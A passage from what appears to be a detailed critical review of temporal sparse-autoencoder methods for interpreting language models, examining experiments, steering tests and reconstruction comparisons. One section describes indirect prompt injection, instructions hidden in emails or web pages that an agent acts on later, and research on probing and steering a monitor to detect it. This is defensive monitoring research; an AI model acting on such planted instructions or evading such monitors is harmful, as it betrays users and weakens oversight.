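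A language model like Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" is the same whether the next words are "the boat" or "is tired". That activation can contain both interpretations, but only activations at later words can contain the correction.

Lubana and colleagues clustered the words of such sentences by the similarity of their codes. Clustering by the predictable codes grouped "man" with "the boat", as a verb with its object, while clustering by standard SAE codes matched the misleading interpretation.

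To test this more widely, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 garden-path sentences and a control for each. Some controls replaced the subject, as in "The sailors man the boat", and others added punctuation, as in "The old train, the young fight". They averaged the codes over the subject phrase, the verb and the object phrase, and compared the averages.

They reasoned that the code has to keep every valid interpretation open until the object appears. They therefore predicted that the verb would be about as similar to the subject in garden-path sentences as in control sentences, and much more similar to the object than to the subject.

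The predictable codes matched both predictions. Their verb-subject similarity was 0.47 in one type of sentence and 0.44 in the other, and their verb-object similarity was 0.85 and 0.79. For BatchTopK, verb-subject similarity was 0.05 in one type and 0.44 in the other, while verb-object similarity was 0.77 in both. TopK gave similar results. The standard SAEs therefore matched the second prediction too, and TFA differed from them only in that its verb-subject similarity was about the same in both types of sentence.

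That constancy is doubtful evidence of a correct parse. After "The sailors", "man" is almost certainly a verb, but after "The old" it is more likely a noun. A code that represents the word's grammatical role should therefore differ between the two sentences. The large change in BatchTopK's similarities may reflect this difference, and a code that barely changes may not represent it.

A plain average meets both predictions without any grammar. Suppose the five words of "The old man the boat" have perpendicular vectors $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$, and each word's code is the average of the vectors before it:

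| Word | Code |
|---|---|
| The | 0 |
| old | $a$ |
| man | $(a+b)/2$ |
| the | $(a+b+c)/3$ |
| boat | $(a+b+c+d)/4$ |

The average code of the subject phrase points along $a$, so its similarity to the verb's code is 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the average code of the object phrase. The verb is closer to the object simply because later codes share more of the same context. Replacing "old" with "sailors" swaps $b$ for another perpendicular vector and leaves both similarities unchanged.

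A stronger test would be to train a probe to tell whether "man" is a noun or a verb using only the codes of the words that follow it. If the predictable code contains the corrected parse, the probe's accuracy should rise once the sentence has ruled out reading "man" as a noun.

### A map learned from a random walk

The preprint also includes a test that the ICLR version leaves out. It uses a task from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Lubana also worked on. The researchers placed unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a grid, walked from word to neighbouring word, and gave a language model the resulting list. After enough steps, the model predicted neighbours of the current word. The words' average activations also formed the grid when plotted with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest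 variation.

Lubana and colleagues used walks of 500 tokens on a grid of nine words. The raw activations of Gemma-2-2B already showed the grid. The predictable codes also showed it clearly, but the novel codes and the standard SAE codes showed it only partly. TFA therefore preserved a layout that was already visible in the activations, while standard SAEs partly obscured it.

Lubana and colleagues computed three principal components and plotted either the first two or the last two, whichever pair showed the grid better. Park and colleagues had used a numerical measure, Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar representations. Applying this measure to the full codes would avoid having to choose which components to plot.

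A grid can appear in the activations even if the model doesn't represent the graph as a whole. The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* explains the grid more simply, through attention heads that copy information from the previous token. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so a word's activation, averaged over many visits, contains some of each neighbour's activation.

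The post tests this with 16 random vectors, one for each word on a four-by-four grid. PCA initially shows no pattern. After each vector has the average of its neighbours' vectors added to it once, PCA shows a clear grid. Three words in a row illustrate why. Let their vectors be $a$, $b$ and $c$, all perpendicular. Mixing gives

$$a + b, \qquad b + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + c), \qquad c + b$$

The similarity is 0.87 between the first and second mixtures and 0.50 between the first and third, so neighbouring words are now more alike than words two steps apart.

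Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. Switching off the 32 heads that attend most strongly to the previous token disrupted the grid. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads, which look up what followed the same word earlier in the text, left the grid intact, although the model's accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40.

TFA's attention step mixes the activations further by averaging over earlier tokens to produce the predictable code. If this average gives weight to recent words in the walk, it should strengthen the grid even if TFA has learned nothing about graphs. Comparing the predictable code with a plain average of recent activations would test this, but Lubana and colleagues did not make that comparison.

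Mixing may not fully explain how the language model represents the graph. According to the blog post, the previous-token heads are active from the start, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* proposes a theory that representations converge both over the context and across layers, which biases them towards smooth patterns. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave models walks that mixed two graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the activations contained both layouts at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. They conclude that neither copying recent transitions nor tracking the whole graph can alone explain the results.

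It is also uncertain how much language models use the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) found that models could continue a walk but struggled to use its structure later when the walk was in the user's prompt. It calls the representations "largely inert". A later study, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), adds worked examples to the prompt and asks for the word two steps away, because a model can answer a one-step question by copying an adjacent word. A clear grid in a code is therefore weak evidence about how the model makes its predictions. The next section covers a more direct test, which is to edit the code and observe the effect.

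### Speakers in a conversation

The last test used 1,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset, cut to their first 350 tokens. The activations came from the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, but Lubana and colleagues had trained TFA and the SAEs on the base version, so the test also measured how well the methods transfer. They used UMAP to plot all the codes in two dimensions.

Only the predictable codes separated the user's tokens cleanly from the assistant's. They also changed gradually from early to late positions. In one conversation, their path had a tortuosity (a measure of how much it winds) of 2.0, compared with 24.8 for the raw activations, 26.5 to 32.2 for the standard SAEs and 30.0 for the novel codes. The standard SAEs' paths therefore wound only somewhat more than the raw activations' path.

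It is hard to tell whether the code separates the speakers or only tracks position. Most of the shortened conversations contain a single turn, in which the user writes first and the assistant replies, so early tokens mostly belong to the user and late ones to the assistant. A code that only tracked position would therefore also separate the two fairly well. Conversations with several turns would give a clearer answer, because a code that represents the speaker should return to the user's region of the plot whenever the user writes again.

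### Controls and labelled features

No experiment compares TFA with a plain average of earlier activations, and only some include the raw activations as a control. The ICLR version adds neither control to the comparisons of events and garden-path sentences.

| Experiment | Result for raw activations | Closest test of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Paths through stories | tortuosity 76.9 | TFA without a novel code |
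| Similarity within and across events | none | TFA without a novel code, on example stories only |
| Noise | none | none |
| Slow and fast parts | none | none |
| Garden-path sentences | none | none |
| Random walks | grid visible | mixing of random vectors, in the blog post |
| Conversations | tortuosity 24.8 | none |

A suitable baseline would be easy to build, since Luo and colleagues have already added a running average to a standard SAE after training. Repeating TFA's experiments with the same average applied to raw activations and to BatchTopK codes would show which results require learned attention.

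Even if an average could reproduce some of the patterns, TFA is still useful for seeing where the predictable code changes in a text and which passages resemble one another, without choosing labels in advance. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, computes a map of these similarities for any story a user enters.

The map doesn't show why two passages are similar. Lubana and colleagues describe individual features for the novel code but not for the predictable code. The features they found in the novel code include optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, much like those of a standard SAE. Someone who reads only the labelled features could see less of the slow context than with a standard SAE, since the novel code's similarity to the slow half of the signal is 0.19, compared with at least 0.35 for the standard SAEs.

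The predictable code has an effective rank of only 20 to 30, so describing its main directions may be more practical than describing its features one by one. Researchers would first need to check whether the same directions recur across texts.

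## Do the features help to steer, monitor or explain a model?

Probes and similarity maps show what information a code contains, but not whether a language model uses that information or whether the code is useful in practice. Researchers have therefore tried using the new features to steer a model's output, examine training data, detect hostile text in an AI agent's input, and follow a model through reinforcement learning.

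### Steering Gemma-2-2B with a T-SAE

Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 features, each at nine strengths from 10 to 15,000. They encoded the activation, raised the strength of one feature, decoded the result and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. The only change to the activation is therefore an added multiple of the feature's direction. Llama 3.3 70B then graded each output from 0 to 3 for the presence of the concept that the feature's description names, and separately for coherence.

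The T-SAE gave a better trade-off between the two grades than either of two Matryoshka SAEs, one that the researchers trained and the best one for this model on Neuronpedia. It also worked over a wider range of steering strengths. At the highest strength in the published examples, steering with the T-SAE's feature for medical case reports still produced a plausible report about a 42-year-old smoker, while the Matryoshka SAE's feature for medical research made the model repeat the same digits.

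Bhalla and colleagues explain the difference by noting that steering usually raises a feature's activation at every token. A topic feature can be high throughout a passage of ordinary text, so raising it everywhere leaves the model in a fairly familiar state. A feature for a particular word is normally active only at that word, and raising it everywhere makes the model repeat the word.

Features that stay active longer may plausibly steer better, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Steering only adds a direction, so the T-SAE's advantage must come from the directions it learned. A direct test would measure how long each feature in one dictionary normally stays active and check whether the longer-lasting ones steer better.

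### Different descriptions and different features

The grader judged each output against the description of the feature that produced it, and the descriptions differed between dictionaries:

| T-SAE | Matryoshka SAE | Neuronpedia's Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| vaccines | vaccines | viruses, their genetic material and related laboratory processes |
| breastfeeding and milk | breastfeeding and diapers | milk and mastitis in dairy production |
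| smells and scents | sensory input and perception | physical sensations and experiences of the human body |
| words related to Colorado or colon | Colorado | the state of Ohio |

A text about milk would fully match the T-SAE's description but only partly match Neuronpedia's. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower descriptions may have lowered the Neuronpedia SAE's success. Grading all three outputs against one shared description, such as "milk", would remove this problem.

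The choice of features may also have favoured the T-SAE. The published list has 29 rows with index numbers. If the high-level group is numbered first, as in the paper's formulas, 22 of the T-SAE's features are high-level. The other seven, including those for vaccines and smells, would be low-level features, which the contrastive loss does not train. Only 15 of the Matryoshka SAE's features come from its inner dictionary, the corresponding group of general features. Part of the T-SAE's advantage could therefore come from steering with general features more often, and a Matryoshka SAE has such features too.

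This test compares the T-SAE only with other SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs steered poorly, including a benchmark where simple baselines did better. The T-SAE's lead over two Matryoshka SAEs doesn't show that it would beat those simple baselines or a plain instruction in the prompt.

### Steering with chunk-level features

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 1,000 features from each SAE. They added a feature's direction at every position of the prompt and of a continuation of up to 32 tokens. A judge model compared the result with an unsteered continuation and gave two marks from 0 to 100: $C$ for movement towards the feature's described concept, and $H$ for how much coherence remained. The score for one output was

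$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

An unchanged continuation has $C$ = 50 and $H$ = 100, so it scores 50. Wang and colleagues tested each feature at five strengths from 1 to 10 and kept the best score. If a feature changed nothing at those strengths, they tried strengths up to 50. Mean-Chunk, which reconstructs the average activation of a span, had the highest average score of all the SAEs.

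Mean-Chunk's training suits steering that adds the same vector at every token. Its features describe differences between average activations, and this kind of steering shifts the average activation by exactly the added vector.

The score is lenient towards incoherent text, however. Using the judge's own scale, three possible outcomes compare as follows:

| Steered output | $C$ | $H$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
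| no change | 50 | 100 | 50.0 |
| clear movement towards the concept, mild loss of coherence | 75 | 75 | 69.4 |
| concept dominates, text unusable | 100 | 0 | 70.0 |

The unusable text gets the highest score. A feature that made the model repeat one relevant word could score well, though Bhalla and colleagues would count it as a failure.

Keeping only the best of five steering strengths also raises the scores. If a direction had no effect and the judge's marks varied randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of the five would average about 62. This affects all the SAEs, so it matters less for their ranking than for the claim that any of them steers well.

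The descriptions may also have put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. The model that wrote them saw whole 128-token passages and had instructions to summarize a general pattern rather than look for a trigger word. Such a description could easily be wrong for a feature that responds to a single word. The judge would then give a low mark even if the feature's direction reliably produced the word.

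### Editing TFA's codes on the grid

Lubana and colleagues also edited TFA's codes on the random-walk task, where a language model learns a grid of nine words from its prompt. The edits produced the expected change for four of the nine words.

That is some evidence that the code affects predictions, but how strong it is depends on how often an edit would succeed by chance. On a three-by-three grid, a word has on average 2.7 neighbours among the other eight words. If success meant only that the model predicted a neighbour of the intended word, random predictions would succeed about a third of the time, and four or more of nine edits would succeed by chance in about 35% of experiments. A stricter definition of success would make the result stronger, but the five failures would still be evidence against the model relying on the grid throughout.

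### A length effect in preference data

Features can also help people examine a dataset. Bhalla and colleagues applied the T-SAE to Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies, in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. The researchers averaged each feature over each response in the first 1,000 samples of the harmlessness data and looked for features that were stronger in the rejected responses.

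Some of the 15 features with the largest differences fit the purpose of the data, such as those for crime and for violent behaviour. Others seemed irrelevant, including features for legal and formal language, quotations and transition words. Reading the examples suggested that these features had large differences because people often had to choose between a harmful reply and a useless one, and preferred the useless one. The useless reply was often a single sentence, while the harmful one was usually longer and more likely to contain quotations and formal prose.

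A token count confirmed that rejected replies were longer, averaging 49.2 tokens compared with 37.8 for chosen ones. This 30% gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The features that seemed irrelevant also correlated more strongly with the difference in length than the safety-related features did. A model trained on these choices could learn to prefer short or evasive replies.

Counting tokens would have found the length effect without an SAE, and length is an obvious property to compare in paired texts. The features were more useful for suggesting what the longer replies contained. They might also reveal a pattern that nobody would think to count, but this example doesn't show that.

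Bhalla and colleagues contrast the T-SAE's list with that of a Matryoshka SAE, which included bicycle components and ecosystem dynamics. But the T-SAE's list starts with "varied text concepts" and includes phone numbers, programming and the word "the". To compare the lists fairly, people could rate the features for relevance without knowing which SAE they came from. Repeating the analysis on pairs of equal length would show which differences remain.

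### Detecting planted instructions

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues tested whether the slow features of a Persistent SAE still indicate the attack at that point.

Luo and colleagues used records of agents running on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, travel and office tasks. Some records contained an injection and others did not. They kept only failed attacks, because a successful one usually ends in an obviously malicious action, which a detector could flag without detecting the injection itself.

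Luo and colleagues then ran the records through a separate model, Gemma-2-2B. They trained a probe on its codes at the last token of the untrusted text and tested the same probe at points up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later points, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

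The other codes may still contain the information despite the drop, because a probe trained at one position detects a particular pattern, and the information may take a different form later. Slow states are running averages, so their form changes less. Training a new probe at each distance would show which codes still contain the information.

Most slow features' own memory fades long before 350 tokens, so the later signal probably depends on new activations. These may reflect the injection itself or the agent's later discussion of it. Researchers could separate these cases by attaching identical continuations to records with and without an injection.

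A monitor that only has to detect injections may not need persistent features. It could check each piece of untrusted text as it ends, when fast features work best, and store the result until the agent acts. Persistent features would be more useful for finding out whether an injection is still influencing the model.

### Changing the monitor's answer

Luo and colleagues tested for such an influence in Gemma-2-2B. They cut off each record at a chosen distance after the untrusted text and asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether the record should be flagged. For each type of code, they combined the directions of the 128 features with the largest probe weights into a vector $v$. They scaled $v$ to 10% of the activation's length and added or subtracted it at the last token of the question.

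Let $m(x)$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The effect of the intervention is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[m(x + \alpha v) - m(x - \alpha v)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. If adding the vector gives a margin of 3 and subtracting it gives −1, the effect is 2. Slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance, while the directions from standard SAEs had small or negative effects.

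This shows that the slow features' directions can change the monitor's answer. But a vector that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to *any* question would also have a positive effect. Asking an unrelated yes-or-no question would test for this. Because a shift in the margin can leave the answer the same, it would also help to know how often the intervention changed the answer, and whether it made the answers more accurate.

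The intervention doesn't test the Persistent SAE's memory either, because it adds a fixed vector at one token without changing how long any feature's state lasts. The selection also differs between the groups, since the 128 features chosen from each are 78% of the slow group but under 2% of the fast group.

Luo and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B only to read the records, not to produce them, so they say they have not shown any causal effect on the Llama agent's actions. Testing this would require training a Persistent SAE on the agent's own activations and intervening while the agent is working.

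### Following a model through reinforcement learning

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses a T-SAE to study how the difficulty of training problems changes a model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They called a problem easy if the original model solved it in all eight attempts, hard if it solved it in none, and medium otherwise. Training on the medium problems gave an average score of 38.1 on five benchmarks, compared with 37.6 for the full set and 31.9 for the hard problems. The original model scored 30.9.

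To look for internal changes, the researchers trained a T-SAE with 24,576 features on the fully trained model, then applied it unchanged to models trained on easy, medium or hard problems. They scored features by how strongly and broadly they responded to a list of words associated with reasoning. A feature counted as newly emerging for one difficulty if its score rose clearly during that training but not during the other two. By this measure, 5 features emerged for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard.

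The researchers take this as evidence that the model uses internal mechanisms for hard problems that it does not use for easier ones. Some of the 35 features promote words for implication, hypothesis or optimisation. But most of the others promote rare words or have only weak effects, and the appendix describes them as probable statistical artefacts. Training on hard problems was also less stable, and larger random changes could push more features past the threshold. Repeating the training with another random seed would show how many of the 35 emerge again.

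In other experiments in the study, features for the word "is" and for connecting words such as "therefore" became stronger on hard problems. These words can occur in both good and bad reasoning. The scoring method depends on particular words, so a rising score may reflect a change in the model's style rather than its reasoning.

The study compares the T-SAE with a standard SAE by grouping features according to the token that activates them most. The counts cover the 200 most common such tokens:

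| Kind of token | Standard SAE features | T-SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning words | 2,837 | 2,875 |
| digits | 4,044 | 3,447 |
| punctuation and white space | 1,987 | 1,178 |
| structural tokens | 217 | 989 |

The T-SAE has only 1% more features for reasoning words, which is little reason to prefer it for studying reasoning. The comparison also doesn't show whether a standard SAE would have led to different conclusions about the training. The researchers would need to count emerging features with both SAEs to find out.

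The study also used the T-SAE's reasoning features to guide training. These features adjusted how much each token contributed to an update, and supplied a substitute reward when every attempt at a problem had received the same reward. The average benchmark score was 38.4, compared with 36.7 in the same table for ordinary training on the full set. The whole gain comes from two more correct answers on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and about three more on the AMC test. Scores on the other three benchmarks fell slightly. The study's more detailed table gives 37.6 for ordinary training, which would cut the gain from 1.7 points to 0.8. Guiding the training with standard SAE features, or with randomly chosen ones, would show whether the T-SAE contributed anything.

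One of the clearest signs of harmful training in the study was a drop in response length, which can be measured without an SAE. When the model trained repeatedly on a single geometry problem that rewarded a bare answer, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Most of the drop came within the first 20 steps, before accuracy on other problems fell, and the researchers recommend monitoring response length as an early warning.

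## Do the comparisons between methods hold up?

The papers that introduced the T-SAE, TFA and the Persistent SAE each report that their method reconstructs activations about as well as a standard SAE. Later retraining supports this for the T-SAE but not for TFA. Luo and colleagues retrained both methods to compare them with their Persistent SAE, and Wang and colleagues retrained the T-SAE to compare it with chunk-level SAEs. Both groups were proposing their own method, so they had more reason to tune it than the others.

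### Reconstruction after retraining

The table gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE) in the three papers. The evaluation texts differ, so only scores in the same row are directly comparable.

| Model and paper | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | T-SAE | TFA | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, TFA paper (web text) | 0.79 | – | – | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, T-SAE paper | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | – |
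| Gemma-2-2B, Persistent SAE paper | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, T-SAE paper | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Pythia-160M, Persistent SAE paper | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The comparison between the T-SAE and BatchTopK roughly holds up. Bhalla and colleagues found that the T-SAE explained 0.01 less of the variance, and in the retraining the difference was 0.01 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma.

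TFA's result does not hold up. Lubana and colleagues found that TFA matched BatchTopK on web text and computer code, and was 0.01 ahead on stories. In the retraining on Gemma, TFA was 0.11 behind, leaving 38% of the variance unexplained compared with BatchTopK's 27%, despite having a billion more parameters.

### Why did the retrained TFA do worse?

This gap is surprising because TFA contains a kind of standard SAE as a special case. If its predictable code were zero everywhere, its novel code would encode the activation directly, with the same limit of 20 active features. Training should therefore be able to get close to a standard SAE's accuracy without using the context.

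Two design differences could account for part of the gap. The retrained TFA used TopK for its novel code, while the baseline used BatchTopK. This probably matters little, since the two differed by at most 0.01 in Lubana and colleagues' own tests. The retrained TFA also used one dictionary for both encoding and decoding, as the original TFA did, whereas the baseline learned a separate matrix for each.

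The training conditions differed more. Luo and colleagues trained every method on about 500 million tokens, half as many as Lubana and colleagues used. They also gave TFA 16,384 features, while the original Gemma TFA mainly used about 10,000. The number of parameters in the attention matrices grows with the square of the dictionary size, so if those 10,000 features were nearly the whole dictionary, the retrained attention step had about 2.7 times as many parameters and half as much training text. Luo and colleagues also used only about 2,048 tokens per training step, or eight sequences of 256, and trained TFA at the same learning rate as the much smaller SAEs.

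Undertraining is therefore a plausible explanation, but Luo and colleagues did not test it by training for longer or trying other learning rates. They also used only one sparsity limit, 20 features, and TFA might match standard SAEs at a looser one. Lubana and colleagues describe TFA as an example that others should improve, and say they did not tune it much. The retraining shows that TFA can do badly under settings that suit standard SAEs. Training both methods at several sparsity limits until their losses stop falling would show whether the gap comes from TFA's design.

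### Counting what the decoder reads

Comparing methods by FVE is fair only if their codes are about equally complex. A standard SAE limited to 20 features reconstructs each activation from about 20 non-zero numbers. A Persistent SAE's decoder also uses what remains of earlier activations, and TFA's also uses the dense predictable code. Neither of these additional inputs counts towards the limit.

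Luo and colleagues left TFA out of their main comparison for this reason. In an appendix, they kept only the largest entries of each trained code, set the rest to zero and measured the reconstruction again. These are the FVE scores on Gemma-2-2B:

| Entries kept | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | T-SAE | Persistent SAE | TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.717 | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.689 | 0.294 |
| 40 | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.319 |
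| 80 | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.340 |
| 320 | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.369 |
| all | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.623 |
| average number of non-zero entries | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 559.5 | 3,677.5 |

The standard SAEs gain a little between 20 and 40 entries because BatchTopK gives some tokens more than 20 features. Over the whole range, the Persistent SAE gains 0.036, three times BatchTopK's 0.012. Luo and colleagues conclude that the Persistent SAE does not benefit from its extra entries. This is nearly right for the hundreds of small leftover entries, since 80 entries do as well as all 560. But with only 20 entries, the Persistent SAE is 0.028 behind BatchTopK, so it nearly matches BatchTopK on Gemma partly because more of its entries are read. It also has slightly more new activations per token, 22.6 compared with 19.7.

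TFA's score rises from 0.369 with 320 entries to 0.623 with all of them, so the predictable code contributes a great deal. This helps to rule out the training failure in which the novel component takes over, because the score would then have levelled off soon after the 20 novel features.

### Is the limit fair to a dense code?

TFA's code is dense by design, so cutting it to 20 entries puts it at a disadvantage. The cut can also do more harm than just removing information, because entries of the predictable code can be negative and cancel positive ones. Suppose two features have nearly the same direction and strengths of 5 and −4, so that together they contribute about 1. If the cut keeps only the larger one, the contribution becomes 5, an error of about 4, whereas dropping both would give an error of about 1.

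Counting non-zero entries also overstates the complexity of a code whose entries rise and fall together. The original TFA's predictable code, for example, had an effective rank of only 20 to 30. Lubana and colleagues point out that research on sparse coding also uses rank sparsity, which limits the number of directions instead of the number of entries. If one set of 30 directions worked for all texts, a token's code would need about 50 numbers, 30 for the predictable component and 20 for the novel one. Reconstructing activations from those 50 numbers would be a fairer test of TFA than keeping its 20 or 40 largest entries.

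The retrained TFA still did poorly overall, scoring only 0.62 even when the decoder read everything. The count also changes how to interpret the original result, in which TFA matched the standard SAEs on web text. TFA had the help of a dense code that the standard SAEs lacked, so the match is not evidence that its codes are more efficient.

### What the smoothness score measures

Bhalla and colleagues introduced a smoothness score to test whether features change gradually along a text, and Luo and colleagues adopted it. For each feature that is active somewhere in a text, the score takes the largest change in strength between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the activation at that step. It then averages over features and texts:

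$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|A_s|}\sum_{j \in A_s}\max_{t}\frac{|f_{t,j}-f_{t-1,j}|}{\lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert_2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts and $A_s$ is the set of features active at least once in text $s$. Lower scores mean smoother activations.

Because the formula uses only the largest change, it can rank features in the wrong order. Suppose the activation changes by 50 at every step. One feature switches on at strength 10 when a topic begins and stays there for 99 tokens, so it scores 10/50 = 0.20. Another alternates between 0 and 2 at every token, so it scores 2/50 = 0.04. The second feature counts as five times smoother, although the T-SAE is designed to learn features like the first.

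The scores barely differ over whole dictionaries. In the T-SAE paper, they are 0.12 to 0.13 on Pythia and 0.13 to 0.14 on Gemma for all three kinds of SAE. The T-SAE's training therefore makes one group of features smoother and the other rougher, but the dictionary as a whole is about as smooth as those of the other SAEs. The range was wider in the retraining, from 0.10 for the Persistent SAE to 0.15 for the standard SAEs on Pythia, and from 0.12 to 0.15 on Gemma.

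The size of the T-SAE's advantage also depends on the measure. Bhalla and colleagues calculated the ratio of fast to slow variation on Gemma in several ways. With a Fourier transform, the ratio was almost the same for the T-SAE's high-level group (0.75) and the Matryoshka SAE's inner dictionary (0.77). With an eight-token moving average, the ratios were 3.17 and 5.87.

### Smooth by design

A low smoothness score is weak evidence for a method that trains features directly for smoothness. The T-SAE's high-level features score low on new text, which shows that the contrastive loss worked, but not that the features are more meaningful.

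Luo and colleagues acknowledge that part of the Persistent SAE's smoothness follows arithmetically from its memory coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.9, a feature that switches on from zero scores a tenth of what it would without memory.

The retraining also produced a contradiction on Pythia:

| T-SAE features | Pythia-160M, T-SAE paper | Pythia-160M, retraining | Gemma-2-2B, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
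| high-level | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| low-level | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The two papers agree exactly on Gemma, but on Pythia the retrained high-level features are the rougher of the two groups. Swapping the two retrained figures would bring both within 0.02 of the originals, so someone may have mislabelled them. The reversal could also be real, because Luo and colleagues weighted the reconstruction losses differently. That could have changed the strengths of the features in each group, and stronger features tend to make larger jumps. Either way, the Pythia results do not replicate the T-SAE's smoothness.

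### Smoothing a standard SAE after training

If slow features are useful mainly because they average over time, a user could get the same benefit by averaging the codes of a standard SAE. Luo and colleagues tested this with the Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE to which they had added memory after training. The memory used either one coefficient for all features or a learned coefficient for each. They trained probes on the smoothed codes to predict the exam subject in spliced text, and again scored the probes by AUC.

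| Code | FVE | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| smoothed, coefficient 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| smoothed, coefficient 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| smoothed, coefficient 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| smoothed, learned coefficients, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
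| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The FVE figures for smoothed codes are those after refitting the decoder. BatchTopK and the fixed-coefficient versions add features in random order.

With all features available, simply smoothing a standard SAE's features at 0.9 scores 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. The standard features therefore already contain enough information to follow the subject without a new dictionary, and averaging makes that information easier to read.

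Luo and colleagues treat the smoothed codes' worse reconstruction as a drawback. This matters if a single code has to both reconstruct activations and track the subject. But a user can keep the original BatchTopK code, which has an FVE of 0.73, for reconstruction and track the subject with a smoothed copy, which requires no training beyond the probe.

The Persistent SAE keeps a clear advantage when the probe can use only a few features. Its slowest 1% reach 0.80, compared with 0.64 for a random 1% of the codes smoothed at 0.9. Ranking the features by coefficients learned after training gives only 0.56, which supports the claim that joint training concentrates subject information in a few slow features. However, those coefficients were learned to preserve reconstruction and probably smooth the codes very little. A stronger comparison would rank BatchTopK features by measured persistence and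 then smooth them at 0.9. Smoothing the T-SAE's high-level codes would also show whether they keep their advantage when every method can average over neighbouring tokens.

Dokme and Vishwanath ran a similar control on video and got the opposite result. Smoothing a standard SAE's codes over frames cut the accuracy of an action probe from 19.1% to between 7.1% and 7.8%, while contrastive training raised it to 20.2%. Averaging may remove information that the probe needs, because actions such as pushing an object from left to right involve change. But the control looks doubtful. They state that smoothing makes features more consistent between frames, yet the correlation rose only from 0.277 to 0.280 at one setting and fell to 0.210 at another, when a running average should normally raise it. The video result is therefore weak evidence about what smoothing does to text.

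### How easy are the features to describe?

Bhalla and colleagues found no difference in autointerpretability on Gemma, where the T-SAE, Matryoshka and BatchTopK all scored 0.83. On Pythia the T-SAE was lowest, at 0.81 against 0.83 and 0.85. Luo and colleagues used a different procedure and a different judge model, so their scores are comparable only with each other:

| Features scored | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
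|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, all | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka, all | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| T-SAE, all | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| T-SAE, high-level | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| T-SAE, low-level | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Persistent SAE, all | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest 1% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Persistent SAE, fastest 50% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| TFA, novel code | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Overall, the features of the T-SAE and the Persistent SAE are no easier to describe than BatchTopK's. Luo and colleagues emphasize that the Persistent SAE's fast features match or beat the best baseline, but this compares the fastest half of one dictionary with the whole of another. The half of BatchTopK's features that are easiest to describe would also score above the BatchTopK average.

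The same problem affects their comparison with TFA. It uses the best of the Persistent SAE's three scores, which makes the gap 0.19 on Pythia and 0.11 on Gemma. Using the score for all features reduces the gaps to 0.12 and 0.07. TFA's novel code still does worst, which casts some doubt on Lubana and colleagues' claim that it is as easy to describe automatically as a standard SAE's code. They support that claim with examples, not scores. TFA's design may be part of the reason. The novel code leaves out whatever attention can supply from the context, so a feature for universities might activate at the first mention of a university but not at later ones. A description that names only the subject would then predict too many activations.

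### Scoring tokens or passages

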